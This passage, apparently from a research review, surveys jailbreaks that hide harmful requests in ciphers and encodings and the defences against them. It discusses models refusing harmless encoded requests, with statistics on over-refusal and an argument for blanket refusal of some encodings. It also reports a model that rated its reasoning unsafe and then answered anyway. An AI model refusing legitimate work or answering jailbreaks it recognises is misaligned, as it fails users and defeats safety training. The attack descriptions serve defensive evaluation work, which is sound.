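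*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) offers a possible reason. It examined how the weight changes from safety training affected a model's processing of different prompts. As attacks became stronger, the effect on them became more like the effect on safe prompts. The model had learned something about harmful requests, but strong jailbreaks did not trigger what it had learned.

Attacks may also have little in common inside the model. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), researchers trained probes on nine attack methods and tested them on a tenth method. Average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than random guessing.

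A newer defence, described in *AttentionSwitch* (2026), transferred much better. It selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. The researchers trained it separately on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and automatically generated attack strings, and also on all three together.

| Harmful training data | Attacks rejected | Over-refusal |
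|---|---|---|
| All three types | 96.6% | 10.1% |
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Generated attack strings only | 97.2% | 11.4% |

Training on one type of attack worked about as well as training on all three, so a defence doesn't always need examples of every attack. But human-written jailbreaks and generated strings usually leave the harmful request in readable words, and a defence that gets better at detecting those words may still miss a request written in cipher.

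### The coverage problem

Developers cannot train a model on every cipher. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible letter substitutions, so a training set with a million different tables would include only about one in every 4 × 10²⁰. Substitution is also just one type of cipher. Training can protect against unfamiliar ciphers only if the model learns a general rule.

A model can decode letter substitutions it has never seen, however many there are, if it learns the method that solves all of them, which is to look up each letter in the substitution table. Similarly, a child can learn to add from a limited number of sums, although there are infinitely many, because the same method works for every sum.

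In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a very small model of 9.5 million parameters. They trained it from scratch on more than 250,000 prompts, each with a new random substitution. The prompts alternated ciphertext letters with their plaintext equivalents, and the model had to predict each plaintext letter from the pairs before it.

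The model's accuracy on new tables rose as it received more pairs. It did slightly better than a simple program that looked up letters already in the prompt and guessed the others by how common they are in English. The model needed more pairs to decode random strings of letters, but it could still decode them, which suggests it had learned a general method and was not just guessing likely English.

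The task was easier than reading an encoded request in a chat because each letter was a separate token and the prompt constantly supplied parts of the answer. The result shows that the number of possible tables doesn't prevent a model from learning to decode them. But the task involved no refusals, and refusing harmful requests after decoding them is a separate skill.

Two findings suggest that refusal could generalise as well. Probes used by He and colleagues could detect harm in newly learned ciphers, so training might only have to connect that signal to refusal. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that later stages of Tülu 3 training increased the harm gap, the difference between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, by about as much for encoded text as for plaintext.

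But refusal does not carry over automatically, as Li, Sovrano and colleagues found with Llama 3 8B. Training on encoded refusals might teach a model to refuse harmful requests in any cipher it can read, or only in the ciphers used for training.

### A filter tested on a new encoding

Peng, Michael and colleagues came closest to testing this, but they trained a separate input filter, Llama Guard 2, instead of the chat model. The filter screened each prompt before it reached GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B. They wanted to know how quickly a developer could respond to a new attack after seeing only a few examples.

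The researchers used six kinds of attack, including ciphers. The cipher examples used for training were in the Caesar cipher and ASCII codes, which represent characters as numbers, while the test of an altered attack used Morse code. For each kind of attack, a language model tried up to 1,000 times to write variations on the examples. The researchers then combined the variations with an equal number of harmless prompts from real conversations.

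Given one example of each kind of attack, the fine-tuned filter reduced attack success by 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on altered ones. Across both sets, average attack success was about 12% without the generated variations and 1.3% with the full number. Another defence, which searched prompts for patterns of text, worked well on familiar attacks but lost much more of its effect on altered ones than the filter did.

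These are averages across six kinds of attack, so they don't show how well the filter handled Morse code. Even a high score on Morse code would be hard to interpret. The harmless training prompts came from ordinary conversations, in which encoded text is presumably rare, so a filter that blocked anything encoded would have fitted the training data well. It would also have blocked harmful requests in Morse code, whether or not it could decode them.

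Peng and colleagues set the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate on ordinary prompts where it had been before training. They tested for over-refusal with prompts from the same source and found only a small increase in refusals. This shows that the filter didn't disrupt normal use, but the test didn't measure how it would treat harmless text in cipher.

A provider might accept a filter that blocks all encoded text if few of its customers need to send any. The provider would still have to decide how to handle Base64 and other encodings with everyday uses.

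*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) suggests that developers may already train chat models on ciphers. In its test, which included images, a Claude Sonnet model refused 69.4% of safe inputs. The paper suggests that over-refusal is worst for formats that appear more often in safety training than in pretraining, and that ciphers are probably one of them. This is a guess, because leading developers keep most of their training data secret.

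### Lessons from training in several languages

Researchers have tested transfer more directly with human languages. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three small models safer by fine-tuning them on the replies that OpenAI's o1-mini, a stronger model, gave to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then tested the fine-tuned models on a different set of prompts.

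The training made the models less safe. The attack success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3 8B, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama 3 8B, although the change for Llama was not statistically significant.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues give three reasons:

- **Unclear refusals.** About a third of o1-mini's replies were "boundary" responses, which discussed a sensitive subject carefully without giving harmful help. The smaller models may have learned to discuss such subjects without learning where to stop.
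- **Copied weaknesses.** o1-mini itself gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of the test prompts, and training on its replies may have passed on and amplified its mistakes.
- **Forgetting.** Narrow training can erase earlier skills, including the ability to refuse. The models' accuracy on school-level maths problems fell by between 4.6 and 7.8 points.

To test the first explanation, they removed the boundary responses and trained the original models again using only simple refusals.

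| Model | Original attack success | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

Qwen and Llama became safer than they were originally, while Gemma's safety improved much less. Accuracy in maths stayed about as low as before, so less forgetting probably does not explain the improvement. Unclear refusals are therefore the best supported of the three explanations. The evidence for copied weaknesses comes mainly from earlier research into bias.

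A developer training a model on ciphers could make the same mistake by using careful but partly helpful replies as examples of refusals. The training data also contained only replies to harmful prompts, and adding ordinary conversations might have reduced the forgetting.

The results in languages absent from training were mixed. Attack success against Llama fell by about 3 points in Swahili and Javanese. Qwen gave fewer meaningless replies in these languages after training, but more unsafe ones. It had become better at using the languages but not at refusing harmful requests in them, which is also the main risk of training on encoded text.

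Other studies have found better transfer. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a method in ten languages, only four of which were in the training data. The method also improved safety in the other six, including languages with little text available for training. It uses the model's own behaviour in well-resourced languages as a guide for the rest. A similar method for ciphers would train the model to treat an encoded request as it treats the same request in plaintext, so the training would include both refusals and helpful answers.

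Even so, training tends to help least in the languages a model handles worst. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks on generative models, describes an experiment where safety training on translated data reduced harmful responses by 10–30% in well-resourced languages but by less than 10% in poorly resourced ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* also found that multilingual safety training helped less in languages with extremely little data. If ciphers follow the same pattern, refusals will transfer best to ciphers the model already decodes well.

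### What a direct test would need

A direct test of transfer would be to train a chat model on encoded harmful and harmless requests, then measure its replies to both kinds in ciphers held out of that training. The conclusions it could support depend on what counts as a held-out cipher.

| What is new in the test | What success would suggest |
|---|---|
| The requests, in a familiar cipher | The model has learned more than the individual examples |
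| The key, such as a new substitution table | It can apply refusal across one type of cipher |
| The type of cipher, such as one that rearranges letters | It can refuse harmful requests in other ciphers it can read |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested new requests in a familiar disguise. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested a new type of encoding, Morse code, but only with a filter and without harmless encoded requests.

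The researchers would also need to check that the model could read each held-out cipher before and after training. If it can read the cipher and refuses only the harmful requests, the training has probably taught it a general rule. If it refuses harmless requests as well, it has probably learned to avoid encoded text. If it answers both harmful and harmless requests, its refusals have not carried over to the new cipher.

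## Telling recognition of harm from refusal of anything encoded

A model may refuse most encoded harmful requests because it recognises the harm or because it refuses anything encoded. To tell which, an evaluator has to send harmless requests in the same encoding. When researchers did this with four small models in 2026, every model refused more than 90% of the harmful requests, but their refusal rates on harmless ones ranged from 30% to 99%.

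### The harm gap

The harm gap is the difference between two refusal rates:

> harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on matched harmless requests

A model that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one has a harm gap of 1. If a model ignores the content and refuses any request with probability *p*, its harm gap is *p* − *p* = 0, whether *p* is 1% or 99%. In an evaluation with only harmful requests, such a model would appear very unsafe at 1% and very safe at 99%.

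Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured the harm gap for four openly available models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used JailbreakBench, a public test set with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, so that topic alone would not separate the two groups.

The main encoding replaced letters with look-alikes from another alphabet. A person would hardly notice the change, but it roughly quadruples the number of tokens per character. The models could decode between 88% and 98% of the harmful requests, so unreadable text cannot explain most of the refusals. GPT-5 mini judged whether each reply was a refusal.

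| Model | Harmful refused: plaintext | Harmful refused: encoded | Harmless refused: plaintext | Harmless refused: encoded | Harm gap: plaintext | Harm gap: encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

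In plaintext, Llama refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, a harm gap of 82 percentage points. Under the encoding it refused 99% of both, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. Qwen refused 91% of harmful encoded requests and 30% of harmless ones, a gap of 61 points. An evaluation that sent only the harmful requests would have made Llama look slightly safer than Qwen and missed the main difference between them, which is that only Qwen still refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones.

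The four models' refusal rates on encoded harmful requests spanned only 8 percentage points. Rates for four identical models would typically span about 4 points by chance. On encoded harmless requests, the actual rates spanned 69 points.

When requests were encoded, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 38% to 91% on harmful requests and from 1% to 63% on harmless ones. Its harm gap shrank slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. The usual measure, the refusal rate on harmful requests, is misleading here because it makes the encoding look like a safety improvement.

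Evaluations rarely include harmless encoded requests. Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers on attacks that transform a request and found only one that reported how often models rejected harmless text transformed in the same way. In that paper, by Handa and colleagues, the rejection rate reached 40% for one model and cipher.

A harm gap of zero is a measure of behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the model detected the harm internally. Zhang and colleagues tried to find out with a probe, which at first separated encoded harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. They then realised that they had trained it on plaintext versions of the same requests, so it could have been recognising individual requests rather than harm. On requests it had not seen, its scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, below its plaintext scores, and they withdrew the result. Testing any probe on enciphered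 versions of its training requests would inflate its score in the same way.

The results also depend on the encoding, so a model's harm gap in one encoding can't be assumed to hold in others. In a second encoding, a decorative Unicode alphabet, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, a harm gap of 0.18. Qwen's gap was 0.77 and Tülu's was 0.38, while Mistral could not read the alphabet.

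Small models can read few encodings, which limits what can be tested on them. Of the seven encodings that Zhang and colleagues tried, only these two gave usable results on more than one model, and none of the models could read Base64. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about how to measure refusal than about how the leading models of late 2026 behave. Those models can read far more encodings, and the look-alike letters are much easier to read than a real cipher.

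### Separating the template from the characters

Attack evaluations usually place the encoded text inside a template that identifies it as encoded and includes instructions to work with the encoding. The model might react to the template, the unusual characters or both. Comparing plaintext with the full attack therefore counts any effect of the template as an effect of the characters.

Zhang and colleagues therefore added a third condition, with the same template around ordinary, unencoded text. This lets them divide the loss into two parts:

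> harm gap lost = (plaintext gap − template-only gap) + (template-only gap − encoded gap)

The first bracket is the effect of adding the template, and the second is the effect of then changing the characters. These figures come from a new set of tests that ran all three conditions together, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Gap in plaintext | Gap with template only | Gap when encoded | Lost to template | Lost to characters |
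|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

The template alone removed most of Llama's harm gap. Llama refused 10% of harmless requests in plaintext and 83% when the template surrounded them, although the requests were still unencoded. The template hardly affected Qwen, which refused 12% of harmless requests with it and 33% when the characters were changed too. For Tülu, the template accounted for most of the loss, and the effect of changing the characters was too small to distinguish from chance. Mistral's gap increased with the template, but that change could also be due to chance.

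The researchers did not establish why the models differ. Llama behaves as one would expect if it had learned the shortcut of refusing whatever looks like a known attack, but Meta has not published the safety data that would confirm this.

Meta and the Allen Institute for AI made Llama and Tülu by training the same pretrained Llama 3.1 model further in different ways. Under the look-alike letters, one version had no harm gap and the other had a gap of 0.45. The difference must therefore come from the later training, which a developer can change without pretraining a new model.

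### The harm gap across Tülu 3's training

Tülu 3's developers released the model after each stage of that later training, so the stages can be compared. They were supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model earned a reward only when a program confirmed that its answer was correct. Zhang and colleagues ran the same requests through all three versions, again using the look-alike letters.

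| After | Plaintext: harmful refused | Plaintext: harmless refused | Harm gap | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Harm gap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Preference training | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

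From the first stage to the last, the harm gap rose from 0.55 to 0.80 in plaintext and from 0.20 to 0.46 under the encoding. The difference between the two was 0.35 at the start and 0.34 at the end. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training helped with encoded requests but did not bring them closer to plaintext. As a share of the plaintext gap, however, the encoded gap grew from 36% to 58%.

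The whole improvement came from refusing fewer harmless requests. Refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a difference of five requests, which could be chance. A benchmark with only harmful requests would have shown no progress, or a slight decline.

The implications for adversarial training depend on what the training data contained. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists about 111,000 safety prompts among the 939,000 used for supervised fine-tuning, or 12%. Of the safety prompts, 50,000 came from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from a related collection called WildGuardMix, and the remaining 11,000 from CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should decline because, for example, they are incomplete or impossible to answer. As in the WildJailbreak experiments, including harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones helped prevent over-refusal.

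When Lambert and colleagues left the safety data out of supervised fine-tuning, the model's average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while its other skills stayed about the same.

The Tülu 3 results show how general adversarial training affected refusal in one encoding, but they do not test dedicated training on ciphers. *WildTeaming at Scale* lists 35 of the tactics behind WildJailbreak that its researchers first identified by hand, and none of them encodes a request letter by letter. An automated search then found 5,688 groups of tactics, a few of which may involve encodings.

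The last stage produced the most surprising result. It used no safety data, only about 30,000 prompts that were either mathematics problems or instructions a program could check the model had followed. The plaintext harm gap barely moved, but the encoded gap rose from 0.29 to 0.46. Practice at following instructions exactly may have made the model more likely to work with an unusual format. The change is only slightly larger than about 0.15, which Zhang and colleagues consider the smallest difference their tests can distinguish, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

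A model's harm gap can rise while other measures of its safety fall. Over the same three stages, Lambert and colleagues' own safety average fell from 93.1 to 85.5. On Do-Anything-Now, a set of human-written jailbreaks, the share of harmful requests refused dropped from 88.3% to 62.0%. A model with a harm gap of 0.50 might refuse every harmful request and half the harmless ones, or half the harmful requests and no harmless ones. An attacker would much prefer the second model, so evaluators should publish both refusal rates along with the gap.

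### Scoring errors

Even when harmless requests are included, the harm gap depends on how responses are scored. Mistral refused every request in the decorative alphabet, harmful or harmless, because it could not read them. That would give a gap of zero, the same as Llama's with the look-alike letters, but Llama could read the text. Zhang and colleagues therefore left Mistral's gap undefined.

To detect this problem, an evaluator can ask the model to decode each request and restate it, but this check can also give wrong results. When Zhang and colleagues relaxed their initial requirement of a near-exact match, 328 replies changed from "could not decode" to "decoded". They also had to confirm that the models decoded harmless and harmful requests equally well, since a difference could produce a harm gap by itself. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the two decoding rates were within 2 points. The exception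 was Tülu, which decoded 88% of harmful requests and 78% of harmless ones when they were written in look-alike letters, so a little of its harm gap may reflect differences in decoding rather than recognition of harm.

A different error can make a confused model look cautious. Small models often respond to encoded text by repeating it, and the researchers had told their judge to count such replies as refusals. When they gave it replies containing only encoded text, it recorded a refusal all 1,500 times.

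Zhang and colleagues rejected any result that moved by more than its margin of error when they removed echoes. In one encoding, only 47 of the finished Tülu model's 200 replies were free of echoes, and removing the rest reduced its harm gap from 0.42 to 0.16. Four of the nine measurements of encoded requests across the Tülu stages failed this test. All four were in two encodings other than the look-alike letters, so the comparison relies on the look-alike letters.

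The judge also counted irrelevant replies as refusals, and the check for echoes doesn't catch those. Two other language models re-labelled a sample of the replies and estimated that 63% and 49% of what the judge had called refusals were echoes or irrelevant answers. So some of the recorded refusals probably reflect confusion, even in the results that passed the check.

A judge can also err in the other direction by treating every reply that isn't a refusal as harmful. Zhang and colleagues tried a judge meant to detect successful jailbreaks, but it flagged 61% to 70% of replies to harmless plaintext requests. On harmful requests, the success rate it reported was almost exactly 1 minus the refusal rate, so it added no information about whether an answer was harmful. They discarded its results and published no attack success rates.

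Other tests of automated judges have found large errors of both kinds. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of human labellers on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task found 97.4% of the harmful replies, but only 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful, so it would report about 17% too many successful attacks (0.974 / 0.835 ≈ 1.17). Three general chat models used as judges found between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies.

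The opening of a reply also easily misled chat-model judges. Adding one sentence of refusal before harmful text reversed their verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases. This matters for ciphers because a model may begin with a plaintext refusal and then answer anyway.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested recent models, including Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its judge missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that people had identified. It missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so the errors could also distort comparisons between subjects.

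The choice of judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a rule-based judge put the success rate of one attack at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Zhang and colleagues list twelve flaws they found in their own methods, six of which made models look safer than they were. They think this is not a coincidence, because a broken safety test tends to produce no successful attacks, and a researcher who gets that result has little reason to look for a mistake.

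### The dispute over blanket refusal

Some developers may be content with a model that refuses everything in a given encoding. Few legitimate users write in look-alike letters, and refusing all such text protects against harmful requests that the model would misread. A person with a harmless question can usually resend it in plaintext. In the figures above, Llama refused 99 of 100 harmful requests in look-alike letters and Qwen refused 91, so a developer concerned only with that encoding and those requests would choose Llama. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this argument but take no position on it.

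The case for refusal is weaker for encodings that people use every day. Programmers paste Base64 into chats to find out what a file contains, puzzle fans ask for help with ciphers, and people decorate social media posts with unusual Unicode letters. Someone who copies text from a web page may not know that it contains odd characters. Software that sends text to a model automatically may not be able to rephrase a request after a refusal.

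The disagreement is partly about numbers. Suppose that a share *h* of the requests in some encoding are harmful, that answering one of them does damage *D*, and that refusing a harmless one costs *C*. Refusing everything is then better than answering everything if

> *h* × *D* > (1 − *h*) × *C*

If answering a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, refusing every encoded request is better than answering them all once more than about one in 1,000 is harmful. Requests written in look-alike letters could easily exceed that rate while Base64 requests fall below it. The damage *D* also depends on the model, because a weak one may return nothing usable. A model with a large harm gap can do better than either policy, because it refuses most harmful requests and still answers most harmless ones.

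Zhang and colleagues' measurements also give two reasons to doubt that blanket refusal covers all encoded requests and only those. Llama refused 83% of harmless plaintext requests because a template described them as encoded. It also refused nearly all requests written in look-alike letters, but failed to refuse 41% of the harmful requests written in the decorative alphabet. Those replies were not necessarily useful to an attacker, but a model that refuses requests based on their appearance offers little protection against forms it has not learned to refuse.

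## Training the model to reason about the decoded request

Developers can train a model to work out what a request means and compare it with a written safety policy before answering or declining. This approach suits ciphers because writing out the plaintext first turns an unfamiliar request into the kind the model's safety training covers.

Training models to reason about requests has made many reworded jailbreaks less successful, but there is little evidence on ciphers. A 2026 study found that whether several open reasoning models would refuse or comply was mostly determined before they began to reason. That finding may matter less when the model has to decode the request first.

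### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the best-known version, which the company used for o1 and its other o-series reasoning models. With earlier methods, developers used written safety rules only to label training replies as good or bad, so the model had to infer the rules from large sets of examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules and how to apply them, in five steps:

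1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives this model a request together with the relevant part of the safety policy. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, then a reply.
3. A second model, which can also see the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI filters out the poor ones.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, chains of thought and replies.
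5. In reinforcement learning, the same scoring model rewards replies that follow the policy.

The fourth step is a form of context distillation, which trains a model to behave without some text as it behaved with it. If *c* is the policy, *x* the request, *r* the reasoning and *y* the reply, then

> generate (*r*, *y*) from π(· | *c*, *x*), then minimise −log π(*r*, *y* | *x*)

The policy appears only when the training examples are generated, so to predict the reasoning without it, the model has to learn what the policy contains and when each rule applies. Nobody has to write the reasoning or the replies by hand.

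This loss should also make the model less likely to learn to refuse every encoded request than direct refusal examples would, because reasoning that restates the request and names the rule it breaks differs from one request to the next. The model could still learn to always end its reasoning with a refusal, so the training data would need to include harmless encoded requests.

OpenAI illustrates the method with a request encoded by shifting each letter 13 places. The user asked for a payment method that the police could not trace, for use on a pornography site, and told the model to reply in plaintext without printing the decoded message. o1 decoded the whole request in its chain of thought before refusing it. It reasoned that running such a site might be legal but that hiding from the police suggested otherwise, and that the user had probably encoded the request to get around the policy.

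OpenAI chose this one example, which uses the most familiar shift cipher. It also compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that o1 offered a better combination of resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. The announcement describes "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in training. It gives no separate figures for encoded or non-English requests and doesn't state whether o1's safety training included such requests.

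The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, pointed out that OpenAI's tests used jailbreaks designed for models that did not reason this way. He expected new attacks aimed at the chain of thought.

*Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), an outside evaluation of o1, found the model safer than its predecessors but still vulnerable, especially to "mathematical encoding", which rewrites a request as a mathematics problem. Unlike with a letter cipher, the model can work through the problem without restating the request in ordinary words, which may be why reasoning protected o1 less well against this attack.

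### Safety knowledge that refusal training leaves unused

A model might comply with an unfamiliar attack because it lacks the knowledge to identify the request as harmful, or because training never taught it to use that knowledge. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. They then tested the models on attacks that the training had not covered.

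Evaluators often judge only one reply to each request. Wang, Qin and colleagues also ran a best-of-N test: they sampled N replies and counted the attack as a failure if a classifier judged at least one of them safe. The table gives attack success rates, including those for models they trained to reason with the method described below.

| Attack | 8B, refusal training: one reply | 8B, refusal training: best of 8 | 8B, refusal training: best of 64 | 8B, reasoning training: one reply | 70B, refusal training: one reply | 70B, reasoning training: one reply |
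|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful requests) | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak Chat | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| Self Cipher | 58.0% | 34.0% | 16.5% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |

With 64 attempts, the 8B model produced at least one safe reply to most requests under every attack. The researchers conclude that the model had enough knowledge about safety but that refusal training had not taught it to apply that knowledge consistently.

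The test is generous, however. If each reply has an independent probability *s* of being safe, the chance of at least one safe reply in N attempts is

> 1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ

If *s* is only 5%, the chance of at least one refusal in 64 attempts is 96%. A model that refused at random once in 20 times would therefore appear to have plenty of safety knowledge. The test shows that the model can refuse, but not that it recognises harm. It also doesn't measure how well the model resists attacks, because a real attacker can sample many replies too and needs only one harmful one.

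To explain the failures, the researchers borrowed an inequality from the theory of domain adaptation, which concerns models that meet data unlike their training data. Informally,

> test error ≤ training error + *d* + λ

Here *d* is the distance between the training requests and the test requests in the model's internal representations, and λ is the error that even the best model of that kind would make. More training data reduces the first term. But in the refusal-trained model, unfamiliar attacks lay far from plain harmful requests and were mixed with harmless ones, so *d* stayed large. Decoding a cipher in the chain of thought should reduce *d*, because the plaintext the model writes out resembles the requests it trained on.

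Their proposed training resembles deliberative alignment without the reinforcement learning. GPT-4o received each harmful request with guidelines for reasoning about it. It had to consider the request in steps, reflect on those steps, score each one for safety from 0 to 1, and base its final reply on the scores. One model then checked that the reasoning followed the guidelines, and another checked that the reply was a refusal. The researchers removed the guidelines and fine-tuned Llama on the results.

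Requiring the model to act on its safety scores more than halved the success rate of the Jailbreak Chat attack in a smaller experiment. The attack succeeded 31.5% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 30.0% after training on stepwise reasoning alone. Adding reflection and scores reduced the rate to 11.0%, and tying the reply to the scores reduced it to 4.5%. Before that last change, the model sometimes gave its own reasoning a safety score of zero and then wrote the harmful answer anyway. A model trained to reason about requests can therefore still recognise harm without refusing, as other researchers found when they studied models' internal activations.

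None of these attacks used a real cipher. Despite its name, Self Cipher relies on role play in ordinary language, so the fall from 58% to zero isn't evidence about encoded requests.

The gains also depended on which model wrote the reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B wrote it instead of GPT-4o, persuasion still succeeded 80% of the time against the 8B model. Adding guidelines, such as recognising the user's intent, reduced that to 42%. Two other methods the researchers compared, which train the model's internal representations, defended better against persuasion. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training, they reduced its success rate from 32% to 4% and 2%, while the reasoning method reduced it to 26%. The reasoning model answered 92% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 95% for the original.

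Developers can add a guideline to a model that reasons from guidelines without retraining it. Against an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request, the 70B reasoning model gave harmful answers 58% of the time. When the researchers put a new guideline about role play before each query, that rate fell to 4%. The same addition lowered the 70B refusal-trained model's rate only from 94% to 84%. A guideline telling the model to decode a request before judging it would be an obvious thing to try against ciphers.

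Wang, Qin and colleagues showed the user only the final reply, not the reasoning. Wang, Tang and colleagues explain in *More Thinking, Less Talking* that visible reasoning can leak harmful information and reveal how the model makes its safety decisions.

### How much data the training needs

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,000 examples could be enough to greatly change a small reasoning model's behaviour. The researchers started with about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, leaving about 41,000. DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning and a reply for each request, given the relevant policy. GPT-4o then scored the results for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples received full marks on all three, and the researchers cut these to 1,000, balanced across subjects and sources.

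They fine-tuned five models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Training the 8B model took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards. In the table, safety is the average share of safe replies across four sets of harmful requests, and reasoning is the average score across five tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge.

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
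|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

Safety rose by 40 points on average. On disguised requests from WildJailbreak, the 8B model's share of safe replies rose from 53.2% to 92.8%. Reasoning fell by 1.1 points on average, but one of the reasoning tests has only 30 questions, so small changes in that average are weak evidence of a real change.

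These scores don't measure over-refusal. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) applied STAR-1 to four other reasoning models and tested them on harmless requests and harder harmful ones.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 41.0% | 6.0% | 45.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 39.2% | 21.2% | 49.8% |
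| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 35.8% | 38.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 71.7% | 44.9% | 14.8% |

Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers about half as often, but it also refused nearly half of the harmless requests. All of STAR-1's examples came from collections of harmful requests, so the model saw none that it should simply answer. That would explain the results in the first three rows but not those for GPT-OSS-20B, which became more willing to answer everything. Ri and colleagues found a similar pattern with five other training methods, most of which reduced one kind of error but increased the other. A thousand examples can clearly change how often a model refuses, but it is much less clear whether they teach it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

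The language of the reasoning may matter too. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* describes a small experiment that extended STAR-1 to other languages, using a 1.5B model that reasons in the user's language. Safety carried over better when the training examples included translated reasoning as well as translated requests. A model that decodes a cipher and then reasons in English doesn't need translated reasoning.

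### Consistency training

Another approach, consistency training, teaches a model to respond to a disguised request as it already responds to the plain one, without using the policy. In the simplest version, a developer records the model's replies to plain requests, then fine-tunes the model to give the same replies to the disguised versions.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that training on a fixed set of recorded replies makes a model memorise their wording. Their on-policy version trains the model on replies it produces during training. It starts with two copies of the same model. The student sees the disguised request and writes a reply. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, sees the plain request and assigns a probability to each token of the student's reply. The training signal for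 token *t* is

> δₜ = log π_student(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens, disguised request) − log π_teacher(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens, plain request)

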